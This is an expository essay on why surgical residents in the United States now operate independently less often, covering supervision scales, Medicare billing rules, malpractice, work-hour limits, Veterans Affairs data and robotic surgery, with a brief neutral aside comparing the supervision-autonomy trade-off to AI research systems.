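# The decline of surgical residents' operative autonomy, and the trade-off between supervision and growth in surgeons and AI researchers

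## How surgeons are trained and what operative autonomy means

Operative autonomy is the extent to which a surgeon in training performs an operation and makes the decisions in it without help from the fully trained surgeon responsible for the patient. In the United States, the trainee is called a *resident*, a qualified doctor who spends at least five years learning general surgery in a hospital. The responsible surgeon is called the *attending* (in Britain, a consultant). Residents now operate without an attending at the table far less often than they did twenty years ago, and many of their trainers believe that new surgeons are less capable as a result.

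### Five years of residency

General surgeons treat conditions of the abdomen, breast, skin and thyroid, as well as injuries. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME, 2026), which accredits American training programmes, requires 60 months of clinical experience, at least 54 of them in surgery. A resident must complete at least 850 major operations in that time, including 250 before the third year and 200 as chief resident. Residents begin with a supervisor physically present for the key parts of their work. Before they finish, they must show that they can do common operations, such as hernia repairs and gallbladder removals, with the supervisor merely available. The attending surgeon remains "ultimately responsible" for the patient throughout residency, even when the resident operates.

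Residents spend most of their final year as chief resident. The American Board of Surgery certifies individual surgeons, and its *General Surgery Training Requirements* describe the chief as the most senior resident directly involved in a patient's care, who runs that care under the teaching staff. Candidates must serve at least 48 weeks in the role. They must also act as "teaching assistant" in at least 25 cases, scrubbed (washed, gowned and able to touch the operating field) and guiding a junior trainee through the procedure. Under the Medical University of South Carolina's *Rotation schedule*, fourth-year residents rotate through trauma, children's and chest surgery, two community hospitals and a veterans' hospital. Fifth-year residents return to general surgery as chiefs, with "maximum responsibility" for every aspect of care.

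A resident may log an operation as "surgeon" only after personally performing all of it or its critical parts, and after sharing in the diagnosis, planning and aftercare. The amount of help the attending gave is not part of the rule, so two residents can each graduate with 850 cases but have very different experience of working things out for themselves. The American Board of Surgery now describes case logs as one of several indirect measures that surgeons have had to use to infer residents' readiness.

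After residency, surgeons take two certifying examinations, and most also do a fellowship, which is supervised training in a narrower field such as cancer or children's surgery. Brian George, a surgeon at the University of Michigan who studies resident autonomy, put the share going on to fellowships at 80% in 2017, according to MDedge's *Study identifies gaps in surgical trainees' readiness*. Most surgeons therefore have more supervised training before they practise alone, and may have time to correct weaknesses they had at graduation.

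### Halsted and graded responsibility

The practice of giving trainees responsibility gradually goes back to William Halsted, professor of surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Surgeons before him learned by apprenticeship. *Surgical confidence when operating among residents in surgery* recounts that Halsted visited Europe, admired the formal German system, and brought home principles that most programmes still follow. Trainees care for patients under a qualified surgeon, learn the science of surgical disease, and acquire skill "with graded independence". Halsted's programme began in 1889. According to *Evaluation of Graduates of Residency in Digestive Surgery and Coloproctology*, it immersed young surgeons in practice for years and gradually increased their responsibilities until they reached full autonomy.

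The word "resident" was literal, since these men lived in the hospital. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* describes how they were on call at all hours for little or no pay, and how their seniors discouraged them from marrying. Versions of the system lasted a long time. In *My Transformation as a Trainee in a Halstedian Surgical Residency*, Kornstein (2019) remembers starting as one of eleven interns in a New York "pyramid" programme, which had fewer places at each higher level, and working every other night.

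Halsted's design included supervision, but in practice it could be limited. Sellers, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Paradigms to facilitate autonomy in resident education*, write that residents under the older model "functioned with little oversight", but they give no figures. Rules on billing and working hours, and worries about safety and lawsuits, have since brought attendings back into the operating room.

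The American College of Surgeons (2018) warned against treating autonomy and supervision as two ends of one scale, because a resident can have a great deal of both. Supervision means that the attending watches, checks and is ready to step in, while autonomy concerns who does the operation and who makes the decisions. Sellers and colleagues describe a one-month rotation that tried to provide both. Chief residents had their own operating time and began cases with only a junior resident to assist, and the attending supervised the critical portion. The operations took 22 minutes longer on average, which may help explain why a busy hospital might not offer this every day.

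### One gallbladder, four levels of help

The most common way to rate autonomy is the Zwisch scale, named after the thoracic surgeon Joseph Zwischenberger. DaRosa, Zwischenberger and colleagues introduced it in *A theory-based model for teaching and assessing residents in the operating room*. *The Language of Progressive Autonomy* (George, 2017) describes what the attending and the resident do at each of its four levels. A keyhole gallbladder removal shows the differences between the levels well.

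*Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* divides the operation into four steps. The surgeon exposes the area, dissects a small region called Calot's triangle, X-rays the bile ducts using dye, and frees the gallbladder from the liver. Most of the danger is in the triangle. One duct and one artery run to the gallbladder, and the surgeon has to clip and cut both. The main bile duct is close by and can look much like the gallbladder's duct, and cutting it by mistake is a serious injury. Surgeons therefore clear the tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder, which they call the critical view of safety.

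At the level called *Show and Tell*, the attending performs most of the critical portion of the operation and explains the anatomy while the resident watches. The resident opens and closes.

At *Active Help*, the resident has the instruments and practises the components of the operation, but the attending still leads. The attending stretches the tissue to expose the right layer, points to where the resident should dissect, names the duct and the artery, and coaches each next step.

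At *Passive Help* the resident decides what to do next and the attending follows. The resident sets up each step, clears the triangle and recognises when the view is good enough to clip. The attending acts as a capable first assistant and advises on refining technique and on safety.

At *Supervision Only*, the attending monitors and offers no unsolicited advice. The resident could manage with an inexperienced assistant. If bleeding hides the triangle, the resident is expected to notice, fix most such problems, and know when to ask for help. Recognising trouble is the last responsibility the attending hands over, and she does so only in part, because she is still watching and is still responsible for the patient.

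Attendings move between these levels during a case. Surgeons in the Dutch study *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment* first corrected trainees verbally, and if that did not work, they tended to take over one or both instruments. George tells his residents when he is dropping a level and why, and admits that he often finds it hard to give up control.

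Each level of the scale describes what happened for more than half of the critical portion, so a case rated Passive Help may include ten minutes in which the attending took over the triangle, and those could be the most important part. The scale records how much the attending helped, and researchers infer the resident's autonomy from that. Because a nervous attending can give a good resident too much help, SIMPL, the phone app that many programmes use, collects separate ratings of performance and case difficulty, as *Surgical resident experience with common bile duct exploration* explains. One of the performance grades is "practice-ready", meaning the trainee could do the procedure safely without supervision.

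### Who was scrubbed, and who is ready

Hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, the federal agency that provides health care to military veterans, keep a simpler record. Staff code the level of supervision at the time of each operation instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *Declining surgical resident operative autonomy in acute care surgical cases* (Anjaria, Oliver and Kunac, 2022) uses these codes from 2004 to 2019. The cases fall into three groups. In an *attending primary* case, the attending does the operation. In an *attending and resident* case, both scrub and operate together. In a *resident primary* case, the resident operates while the attending supervises without being scrubbed.

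These codes are useful because they are based on a fact rather than an opinion and cover many years, but they are coarse. The code "resident primary" does not show whether the attending sat silently or talked the resident through every move.

The American Board of Surgery's scale is about *entrustment*, a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a task with a stated, lower level of supervision. In July 2023 the board introduced a national system of "entrustable professional activities", pieces of a surgeon's ordinary work such as managing a patient with gallbladder disease. There are 18 of them in general surgery. The American Board of Surgery's *Frequently Asked Questions about EPAs* (2023) gives four levels and an example of each for the gallbladder:

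- *Limited participation*: the resident can describe the borders of the triangle but struggles to coordinate both hands in dissecting it.
- *Direct supervision*: the resident can explain the critical view of safety but cannot reliably obtain it.
- *Indirect supervision*: the resident obtains the view in routine cases.
- *Practice ready*: the resident can remove the gallbladder in essentially all patients and recognises when to depart from the plan.

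The attending picks the level on a phone in a minute or two, using what they have just seen to judge how much supervision the resident should have next time. Faculty rate the work before, during and after the operation separately, according to the American Board of Surgery's *General Surgery Entrustable Professional Activities Clinical Competency Committee Guide* (2025), so a resident can be practice ready for the operation itself and still need help deciding who should have surgery. Residents do not yet have to reach a particular level to sit the board's examinations. According to the American Board of Surgery's *EPAs for General Surgery*, work on setting standards is due to begin in February 2027, candidates will submit their ratings from 2028, and any required levels would come in 2030 or later.

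The ACGME and the board use "indirect supervision" differently. The ACGME means that the supervisor is not watching or listening but is immediately available, whereas the board may apply the term even when an attending is scrubbed and assisting in a complex case.

The three scales can rate the same operation very differently. Suppose an attending stands unscrubbed behind a third-year resident and dictates each step of the dissection. The Veterans Affairs code is resident primary, the most independent of the three codes, but the Zwisch rating would probably be Active Help and the board rating direct supervision. Now suppose the attending scrubs in, holds the camera and says nothing while a chief resident does a hard case well. The code is attending and resident, which is less independent, but the Zwisch rating could be Supervision Only and the board rating practice ready. A fall in resident-primary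 cases therefore means that residents operate less often without a scrubbed attending. Other evidence is needed to show whether they also make fewer of the decisions or finish training less ready.

### The trade-off and three claims about it

At its simplest, the trade-off is between today's patients and future ones. An attending who scrubs in today may prevent an injury to the patient on the table, but a resident who has never found the way through the triangle unaided may injure another patient a few years later, when no attending is there. The ACGME's principles include both safe care by residents today and safe care by the same residents "in their future practice".

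Complaints about lost autonomy tend to combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that autonomy has fallen, which can be checked against operative records and ratings. The second is that the fall harms graduates, which depends on how surgeons perform once they practise alone. This could be false even if autonomy has collapsed, for instance because fellowships make up for the loss. The third is that the fall protects patients, which depends on how the same patients would have fared with less supervision. This is hard to test because attendings choose which cases to hand over, and presumably choose the ones they expect to go well.

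Closer supervision involves a trade-off only if it both protects patients and makes graduates worse surgeons. The safety of patients treated now must then be weighed against that of the patients those graduates will treat later. There is little to regret if supervision protects patients without making graduates worse, and no benefit to justify the harm if it makes graduates worse without protecting patients.

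An AI researcher is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results, with varying degrees of human direction and review. The same question arises for it because close supervision may catch its mistakes but may also prevent discoveries, or improvement in the system itself, that would have come from working alone.

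## The rules, payments and lawsuits that increased supervision

American attendings returned to the operating table over about thirty years, as regulators, insurers, courts and hospitals gave them reasons to be there. Accounts of the change usually begin with the death of a nonsurgical patient.

### Libby Zion and the limits on hours

Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, died in a New York hospital in March 1984, less than a day after arriving with a fever. Two residents had treated her overnight while an attending advised by telephone. A grand jury declined to indict anyone but criticised the residents' long hours and inadequate supervision. New York State set up a committee of doctors, usually called the Bell Commission after its chairman, Bertrand Bell, and in 1989 adopted its main proposals as rules. The rules limited residents to 80 hours a week and 24 hours at a stretch, and required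 hospitals to keep senior doctors on site at all hours to supervise them.

The requirement for senior doctors affects autonomy more directly than the cap on hours does, since a resident who works 80 hours instead of 100 can still operate alone. With a senior surgeon in the building at three in the morning, a resident who would once have started an emergency operation alone and telephoned later might call the surgeon in first.

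In 2003 the ACGME limited residents nationwide to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. In 2011 it limited first-year residents to 16 hours at a stretch and required a supervisor to be with them or immediately available. In 2017, after a national trial of more flexible hours in surgery, it let first-year residents work 24-hour shifts again but kept the 80-hour week and the supervision requirements.

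Halpern and Detsky (2014), in *Graded autonomy in medical education*, describe a gradual loss of independence since the Zion case and argue that regulators had little evidence for the new approach. They cite a study of intensive care in which results were no better when attendings stayed in the hospital overnight than when residents could telephone them. They wanted regulators to compare several ways of granting autonomy before imposing "one rigid standard on the basis of conjecture alone".

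Meanwhile, concern about medical error had spread beyond tired residents. *To Err Is Human*, which the Institute of Medicine released at the end of 1999, estimated that preventable errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients in the United States every year. Later researchers thought the figure too high, according to the American College of Surgeons' *The autonomy crisis*, but hospitals and regulators paid much more attention to errors afterwards. The report affected residents indirectly, by giving hospitals a reason to watch their complications more closely, though it did not change who had to be in the operating room. An attending who knows that someone is counting her complications may be slower to let a resident do a difficult dissection.

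### What an attending must be present for

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, affects residents' independence through the fees it pays. It pays for care in teaching hospitals in two ways. One set of payments, about $8 billion in 1996, covers part of residents' salaries and part of the cost of the time attendings spend teaching. Attendings can also charge Medicare a fee for each service to a patient. If a resident operates alone and the attending bills for the operation, Medicare may pay twice for the same work. GAO's *Medicare* (1998), a report by investigators who work for Congress, describes three decades of attempts to prevent such double payment.

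Medicare required doctors to provide their services "in person" from 1966. Under guidance issued in 1969, attendings had to be present for major surgery to be paid. The insurance companies that processed the claims enforced this unevenly. GAO found inadequate evidence of the attending's presence in 67% of the claims it sampled for a 1971 report and 49% of those it sampled for a 1986 report. Some of those attendings were presumably present but did not record it, so the figures do not measure how often residents worked alone. In 1994 the agency running Medicare conceded in an internal memo that its instructions were "admittedly ambiguous and have not been vigorously enforced". It issued a clear national rule on 8 December 1995.

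Four days later, federal officials announced that the doctors' practice at the University of Pennsylvania would pay $30 million over false Medicare bills. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac reported that the practice also had to set up a programme to keep its future bills within the rules. The government then began auditing teaching hospitals nationwide. Auditors took a random sample of a year's admissions and checked the notes for evidence that the attending had been present when a resident provided a service. An attending's signature under a resident's note was not enough. Under the False Claims Act, a hospital that lost in court could owe three times the damages plus $5,000 to $10,000 for every false claim. The Department of Justice used one year's errors to estimate what a hospital owed for several years.

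By April 1998 four universities had agreed to pay a total of $67.6 million, and another 37 audits were planned or under way. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center estimated that its ten-month audit cost it about $1.7 million, though the auditors found only $778 in errors. The cases continued into the next decade, when Johns Hopkins, the home of Halsted's residency, settled similar allegations (HHS OIG, *Johns Hopkins University Will Pay $800,000 To Resolve Medicare Fraud Case*).

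A department that lets a chief resident operate with no attending in the room gives up the surgeon's fee, and if it bills anyway it risks a ruinous lawsuit. The safest course is to have the attending there and document it, which reduces the resident's autonomy. For major surgery, the audits changed behaviour more than any new principle did, because the requirement that the attending be present was already decades old.

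In 2026, the rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the attending to be present for "all critical portions" of an operation and immediately available for the rest. She doesn't have to be there for the opening and closing. CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), a manual from the agency that now runs Medicare, explains that a surgeon doing another operation is not immediately available, so she must arrange for a colleague to be. She has to stay throughout procedures lasting five minutes or less. The surgeon herself decides which portions are critical, according to UTHealth's *Teaching Physician Attestations*, a guide for doctors at a Texas medical school.

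Supervising by video does not satisfy the rule for most operations. CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025) limits virtual presence to visits that are also held by video, although the regulation allows it somewhat more broadly at rural training sites.

The regulation requires attendings to be present but does not mention scrubbing. *The autonomy crisis* states that Medicare has required attendings to be "present and scrubbed" for critical portions since 2002, which is stricter than the regulation. An attending who watches, unscrubbed and silent, while a chief resident removes a gallbladder can still bill for the operation, and the Zwisch scale would class that case as Supervision Only. Medicare's rules therefore help explain why attendings are in the room, but not why so many are scrubbed or why they take over the dissection.

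### Overlapping operations

The Medicare manual allows a surgeon to bill for two overlapping operations as long as their critical portions do not coincide. A surgeon could therefore finish the critical portion of one operation, leave a resident to close, and start on the next patient. Medicare pays no surgeon's fee for three operations at once.

In October 2015 the *Boston Globe* reported that some surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital were running two operations at once, often without the patients' knowledge. The American College of Surgeons advised the following year against performing the critical parts of two operations at the same time, and a Senate committee asked hospitals about their policies. Many hospitals now define the practice in writing. The University of Florida, for example, defines "concurrent surgeries" as operations whose critical parts happen at the same time under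 one attending.

When hospitals restrict overlapping surgery, residents lose some of their time in the operating room without their attending. Most of that time was probably spent on opening, closing and routine work, since Medicare already required the attending to be present for the rest. Residents open and close even at the lowest Zwisch level. The restrictions may still have given residents less practice at managing a room and deciding when to send for help, but they are unlikely to have taken away many decisions in the most dangerous part of an operation.

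### Lawsuits and the fear of them

American courts can hold an employer or supervisor responsible for a subordinate's mistakes under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). An attending therefore has a legal reason to watch residents closely, and closed malpractice claims give some idea of how strong that reason is.

The most careful study is *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007). Doctors reviewed 1,452 claims from five insurers and identified 889 in which an error had injured a patient. Trainees had played an important part in 240 of these. The reviewers judged that poor supervision had contributed to 54% of the trainee cases and 7% of the others. That gap is partly a matter of definition, because fully trained doctors usually have no supervisor. The reviewers also knew that each patient had been harmed, which makes it easier to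 conclude that supervision was poor.

Only 32% of the trainee cases arose from operations. Among the cases where a trainee's lack of skill or knowledge had contributed, the main task was making a diagnosis in 48% and performing a procedure other than delivering a baby in 21%. In one example, a surgical resident missed a bile leak after an abdominal operation. Having an attending present only during the operation would not have prevented that error.

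Thiels and colleagues (2018), in *Medical malpractice lawsuits involving surgical residents*, looked at about 87 lawsuits. Lack of direct supervision by the attending came up in 48 of them (55%), according to HealthDay's *Peri-op management key in surgical resident malpractice* (2017). That is very close to Singh and colleagues' figure, which was based on doctors' judgments rather than on what lawsuits cited. The patient's side won a verdict or settlement in 48% of the lawsuits, with a median payment of $900,000 and a maximum of $32 million. Junior residents appeared mainly in cases about medical decisions, and Thiels and colleagues stressed care before and after the operation.

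Other counts make supervision look less important. *Malpractice allegations*, a study of a large claims database from 2007 to 2016, identified a resident in only 4% of cases. Supervision was the main allegation in one case, although it was a contributing factor in 26%. Regenbogen and colleagues studied technical errors in surgery, whether or not a resident took part. *Studies reveal factors contributing to technical errors in surgery and medical errors* gives their figure for poorly supervised residents as 9%. Difficult anatomy and other complications of the patient's condition contributed to 61%. The percentages differ so much largely because the researchers studied different sets of cases.

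None of these studies counted the operations that residents did alone without harm, so none can show that independence makes a lawsuit more likely. But when a patient was hurt and a resident was involved, the complaint often included the attending's absence, and knowing this may be enough to make attendings stay in the room.

Insurers pass on advice drawn from malpractice claims. *An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* compared claims closed between 2012 and 2016 in which trainees were directly involved with other claims from the same hospitals. The researchers concluded that the trainee claims commonly involved procedures, often with inadequate supervision, and they urged training directors to improve their supervision policies. In 2020 CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals, repeated the advice in a notice with the same title. An attending who has never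 been sued can therefore work under a policy prompted by other people's lawsuits.

Fear of litigation is harder to measure. *The autonomy crisis* cites *Johnson v. Kokemoor*, a 1996 Wisconsin case, to illustrate the legal risk attendings face, but the case did not involve a resident. The patient sued because her surgeon had not fully disclosed his own inexperience.

In *Factors Influencing the Entrustment of Resident Operative Autonomy* (2021), Senders, Brady and colleagues surveyed 60 attendings and 38 residents in one large programme in Cleveland, using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Residents tended to agree that worries about malpractice prevented attendings from handing over more of the operation (average 4.89), while attendings tended to disagree (3.35). When asked to pick up to three main barriers, fewer than 10% of respondents chose malpractice. Attendings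 may be reluctant to admit that they fear lawsuits, but residents are also guessing at attendings' motives.

### Operating time and record-keeping

Teaching in the operating room takes time, and surgeons have had less to spare since Congress reformed Medicare's fees in 1989. Medicare now pays according to "relative value units", which measure the work a procedure normally involves. An attending who lets a resident work slowly earns the same for removing a gallbladder and may have to give up the last operation of the day. *The autonomy crisis* notes that operations with residents generally take as long as those without them, or somewhat longer.

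The residents in Cleveland saw this as a serious obstacle. They gave an average of 5.50 to the statement that their institution's focus on efficiency prevented autonomy, and 5.09 to the statement that limited operating time did. The attendings' averages were 4.27 and 3.71.

Record-keeping takes residents away from the operating room. Lazar, Lin and Johnson (2026), in *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?*, cite a 2018 study in which second-year residents spent a median of 28.9 hours a week on electronic records. Across all five years of residency, documentation took up about 30% of an 80-hour week. Lazar and colleagues argue that, as a result, junior residents miss straightforward operations and get to know fewer attendings well, and are then trusted with less when they return to the same service as seniors.

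This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Residents who spent more time on records tended to log fewer operations, but the correlation was only −0.2, so time spent on records would account for about 4% of the variation in case numbers. The study also did not measure autonomy.

### Fewer hours and less independence

Surgeons often blame the 80-hour week for the loss of autonomy, but the evidence does not suggest that residents' case numbers collapsed after it began in 2003. If the limit had reduced autonomy mainly by making residents miss operations, case numbers should have fallen. Ashraf and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of this question in 2023. According to Lazar and colleagues, 11 of the studies found that total case numbers had stayed the same or risen, and seven found that they had fallen. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones.

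Case numbers are also a poor measure of independence, because the logs don't include the attending's help. *The autonomy crisis* reports that chief residents' total cases stayed level for several years, while the number in which they took charge as teaching assistant steadily declined.

Shorter hours could still reduce autonomy, because a resident sent home after a night on call may lose the chance to build trust with one attending over several cases in a row. *The autonomy crisis* describes work by Williams and colleagues, who found that a resident's performance in one case was the best predictor of how much autonomy the resident received in the next. The attending's usual habits were the second-best predictor. Attendings and residents in Cleveland agreed that more time together led to more autonomy (averages of 5.90 and 6.16), but both groups disagreed that limits on hours stood in the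 way (3.33 and 3.47). Their answers are evidence against the view that the 80-hour week is the main cause of lost autonomy.

Medicare's billing rule also cannot explain the whole decline. Veterans Affairs hospitals do not bill Medicare for operations, so the rule could not have directly affected their cases, yet resident-primary cases became much rarer there between 2004 and 2019. The rule may have had an indirect effect, since many attendings at these hospitals also work at university hospitals and may bring their habits with them. The agency also has its own supervision rules. The national rule and most of the large settlements came years before 2004, so either their effects took a long time to spread or something else kept reducing autonomy. Robotic surgery, in which one person usually controls the instruments from a console, is a possible later cause.

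Researchers cannot easily separate these influences because a typical teaching hospital faced most of them between 1995 and 2003: the billing rule, the audits, *To Err Is Human* and the 80-hour week. A comparison of residents before and after 2003 therefore reflects more than the change in hours. The best-supported conclusion is that billing rules gave attendings a strong reason to be in the operating room, and several weaker pressures gave them reasons to take a larger part in the operation once there.

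### How residents and attendings explain it

Residents and attendings in the Cleveland survey agreed that difficult operations were the most important barrier, or close to it, but disagreed about how much each group was at fault. Residents' skill was a main barrier according to 72% of attendings and 32% of residents, while attendings' lack of confidence was one according to 17% of attendings and 58% of residents. Residents also rated their own preparation for the operating room at 6.18 out of 7, while attendings rated it at 4.87.

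| Statement in the Cleveland survey | Attendings' average | Residents' average |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy depends on the resident's clinical skill | 6.28 | 5.29 |
| Cases are too complex to hand over much of them | 3.87 | 5.18 |
| Scrutiny of patient outcomes prevents autonomy | 3.39 | 4.67 |
| Medicare's rules prevent autonomy | 3.27 | 4.25 |
| Residents receive appropriate autonomy | 5.47 | 4.50 |

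Fewer than 10% of respondents named Medicare and other legal rules as a main barrier, and fewer than 10% named limits on hours. The rules may still have contributed to the decline, because Senders and colleagues asked what limits autonomy now, not what reduced it over twenty years. Also, 62% of the attendings had trained in 2000 or later, and surgeons who have always had an attending in the room may regard that as normal. However, attendings who had trained in earlier decades did not report giving residents more autonomy than their younger colleagues did, although only ten attendings had trained before 1990.

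On average, attendings slightly disagreed that giving residents autonomy puts patients at risk (mean score 3.70), but 53% believed they had seen a complication caused directly by a resident's participation. An attending who remembers such a case may scrub in even when no rule requires it.

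## Operative records: how far autonomy has fallen

The best evidence of how residents' independence has changed comes from Veterans Affairs hospitals, which record whether the attending scrubbed in each operation. *General surgical resident operative autonomy vs patient outcomes* (Kunac, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) used a database of 698,391 general and vascular operations. At teaching hospitals, the share of cases that residents performed without the attending scrubbed fell from 15% in 2004 to 5% in 2019.

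Five kinds of operation made up 73% of the resident-primary cases. Within those five, hernia repairs accounted for 55%, gallbladder removals for 18%, leg amputations for 17%, appendix removals for 7% and open bowel removals for 3%. Hernia repairs were therefore about 40% of all the operations residents did without a scrubbed attending. Residents lost independence largely in routine work, which a new surgeon will be expected to manage alone.

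Anjaria and colleagues found that the resident-primary share also fell in emergency operations, from 9.9% to 4.1%, compared with a fall from 8.9% to 2.9% in planned operations. These shares are lower than Kunac's, presumably because the totals include more kinds of operation, but the relative fall in planned surgery is again about two-thirds. The smaller fall in emergencies is a little surprising, because emergencies should have been affected most if the main change had been that senior surgeons now came in at night.

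### Differences between specialties

*Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon* (Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) covers 862,425 operations across every surgical specialty at 122 Veterans Affairs hospitals. In each operation, a nurse had listed a resident as the primary surgeon. By the paper's yearly counts, the share of these operations in which the attending was not scrubbed fell from 19% in 2004 to 10% in 2019.

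This is a fall of about half, compared with two-thirds in general surgery. The fall is smaller partly because the sample includes specialties in which attendings stay unscrubbed more often. Another reason is that the sample excludes operations in which the attending was listed as the primary surgeon, so it misses any autonomy residents lost when attendings took over whole cases.

| Specialty | Operations with a resident as primary surgeon, 2004–2019 | Attending not scrubbed |
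|---|---|---|
| Urology | 133,093 | 27% |
| Orthopaedics | 200,444 | 21% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 39,260 | 16% |
| General surgery | 279,246 | 10% |
| Neurosurgery | 50,827 | 10% |
| Vascular surgery | 96,408 | 7% |
| Thoracic surgery | 23,151 | 4% |

*Shares calculated from the counts in Kashner and colleagues.*

Urology residents have the most independence, possibly because urologists do much of their work through a thin scope with the view on a screen, which an attending can follow without touching anything. But these residents have lost much of that independence. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology*, a review by Khosla, Keenan and Raman (2025), reports a 44% relative fall in the urological operations that residents completed autonomously. In Veterans Affairs hospitals, the resident-primary share of common urological operations fell from 44.4% in 2004 to 25.1% in 2019.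 Urology residents still had more independence in 2019 than general surgery residents had in 2004. The share fell in each of the common procedures examined, so a shift towards harder operations cannot be the whole explanation.

Chest surgery residents had little independence to begin with, and the share of resident-primary cases fell from 3.7% to 0.5%, according to figures cited in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026).

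Autonomy rose less with seniority than one would expect under graded responsibility. In Kashner's sample, the attending was unscrubbed in about 8% of operations by first-year residents and 17% of those by residents in their fifth year, the last year of general surgery training.

The share of operations without a scrubbed attending jumped from 13% in 2015 to 24% in 2016, then dropped to 12% in 2017. Attendings are unlikely to have changed their habits so sharply and then changed them back, so a recording problem is more likely. Excluding 2016, the share declined steadily, and nearly two-thirds of the decline had happened by 2011. The share fell because the number of these operations in the sample fell, from 10,069 in 2005 to 5,383 in 2018, while the number with a scrubbed attending hardly changed.

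### Differences between hospitals

At about a quarter of the hospitals in Kashner's sample (31 of 122), no resident operated as primary surgeon with the attending unscrubbed. A resident's chances of operating independently therefore depend partly on where the programme sends them.

The number of residents at a hospital seems to matter. Anjaria, Kunac and Oliver (2022), in *General surgery resident complement and operative autonomy*, divided 92 Veterans Affairs hospitals by their funded general surgery positions:

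| Resident positions | Resident-primary share, 2004–2019 | Relative fall over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 2.1% | 79.5% |
| More than 4, fewer than 7 | 6.8% | 73.3% |
| 7 or more | 9.9% | 64.7% |

A practical explanation is that most operations need two people. The attending can stand back if a second resident is free to assist, but otherwise has to scrub in and hold the tissue. Hospitals with many residents may also differ in other ways, such as having closer ties to a university or more experienced teachers. The study also used the number of positions in 2017–18 for all fifteen years. Even the hospitals with the most residents lost nearly two-thirds of their resident-primary cases, so a shortage of assistants cannot explain the general decline.

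### What residents' case logs show

The logs American residents submit to graduate do not show a similar fall. In *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) Surgery Resident Operative Logs*, Drake, Aarabi and colleagues (2017) examined national averages for the 24,432 general surgery residents who graduated between 1990 and 2013. Residents in the last four classes before the 80-hour weekly work limit averaged 949 major operations. The average fell to 913 during the transition, then recovered to 946 for the first four classes that trained entirely under the limit.

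Later totals are higher still. *A 20-year review of surgical training case logs* (Kearse, Zeineddin and colleagues, 2021) found that residents graduating in 2019 had done 10.7% more cases than those graduating in 1999, mostly because they did more in their junior years. Part of this growth may reflect a change in how cases are counted, since in 2011–12 the ACGME began allowing two residents to claim credit for different parts of the same operation.

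The mix of operations residents perform has changed more than the total number. Kearse and colleagues found that operations on the abdomen and digestive tract rose from 47.2% to 58.4% of the total, while vascular operations fell from 19.9% to 10.7%. Drake and colleagues report that residents did about ten open repairs of a bulging abdominal aorta in the mid-1990s but fewer than two by 2013, because surgeons now do most of these repairs from inside the vessel. Operations for injuries fell from 73 per resident in the early 1990s to 29 in 2011–13, and most of that drop came before the limit on residents' hours. A resident who sees an operation twice in five years has little chance of doing it independently, even if the attending is willing to allow it.

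Drake and colleagues concluded that if graduates have become less competent, the number of operations is not the cause. They listed the loss of autonomy among several more likely causes, though they could not test this with case logs.

The closest thing the logs have to a measure of independence is the count of teaching-assistant cases, in which a senior resident guides a junior one. *See One, Do One, Teach One* (Sohail, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that nationally the median graduate logged 22 of these cases in 2007 and 38 in 2023. Operations logged as chief resident rose from 229 to 274. Both were slightly higher a few years before 2023, with teaching-assistant cases peaking at 43 in 2016–17. The American College of Surgeons wrote in 2018 that teaching-assistant cases had steadily declined. It may have been relying on older data, but its description does not fit the period in which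 the Veterans Affairs decline took place.

Sohail and colleagues regard the rise as a sign of improving autonomy. They may be right, since a chief who talks a junior through a hernia repair has to understand every step, but the attending may be scrubbed beside them both. Programmes also now have a reason to arrange and record these cases, because residents must log at least 25, more than the median resident did in 2007. The cases are concentrated in a few areas, and the median resident logged none in more than half of the procedure categories.

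The two kinds of record are compatible because residents can perform and teach more operations while doing fewer without a scrubbed attending. The logs are evidence that chief residents still take an active part in operations rather than only watching.

Urology logs, by contrast, suggest a slight decline in autonomy. *Trends in Urology Resident Surgical Autonomy* examined the logs of 364 chief residents at 11 institutions from 2010 to 2021, and scored each case by whether the resident had acted as assistant, surgeon or teaching surgeon. The average score fell slightly each year, and institutions differed widely. The residents chose the labels themselves, but the study still provides some evidence of a decline that does not depend on Veterans Affairs codes.

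### Robotic surgery

An attending in open surgery needs an assistant to hold back the bowel, keep the tissue taut and clear away blood, and a resident who is already doing this can easily take over the next step. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the camera and several instrument arms from a console, so she can leave one arm holding tissue while she works with the others. The resident may be at the bedside changing instruments or watching from a second console. The attending has to give up the controls to let the resident operate, and a busy or nervous attending can finish the operation without the resident.

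For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matt Beane spent two years comparing robotic with open surgery at five hospitals, and interviewed surgeons and trainees at other leading teaching hospitals. Residents in open surgery learned in the traditional way, doing more of each operation as they improved. In robotic surgery they had such a small part that only a minority became competent. Those who did had often specialised early, practised a great deal away from patients, and found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required. Fieldwork like this can show how residents lose their part in operations, but not how often this happens nationally.

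A surgical robot can record who is operating. Guo and colleagues collected data from 59 robotic lung operations at Ohio State University in 2022 and 2023, each with separate consoles for the attending and the trainee. They calculated the trainee's share of the operating by how far the instruments travelled under the trainee's control and by how long the trainee was actively using them. Senior trainees, in their sixth or seventh year after medical school, accounted for 15% of the distance and 23% of the time, while junior residents did almost nothing at the console.

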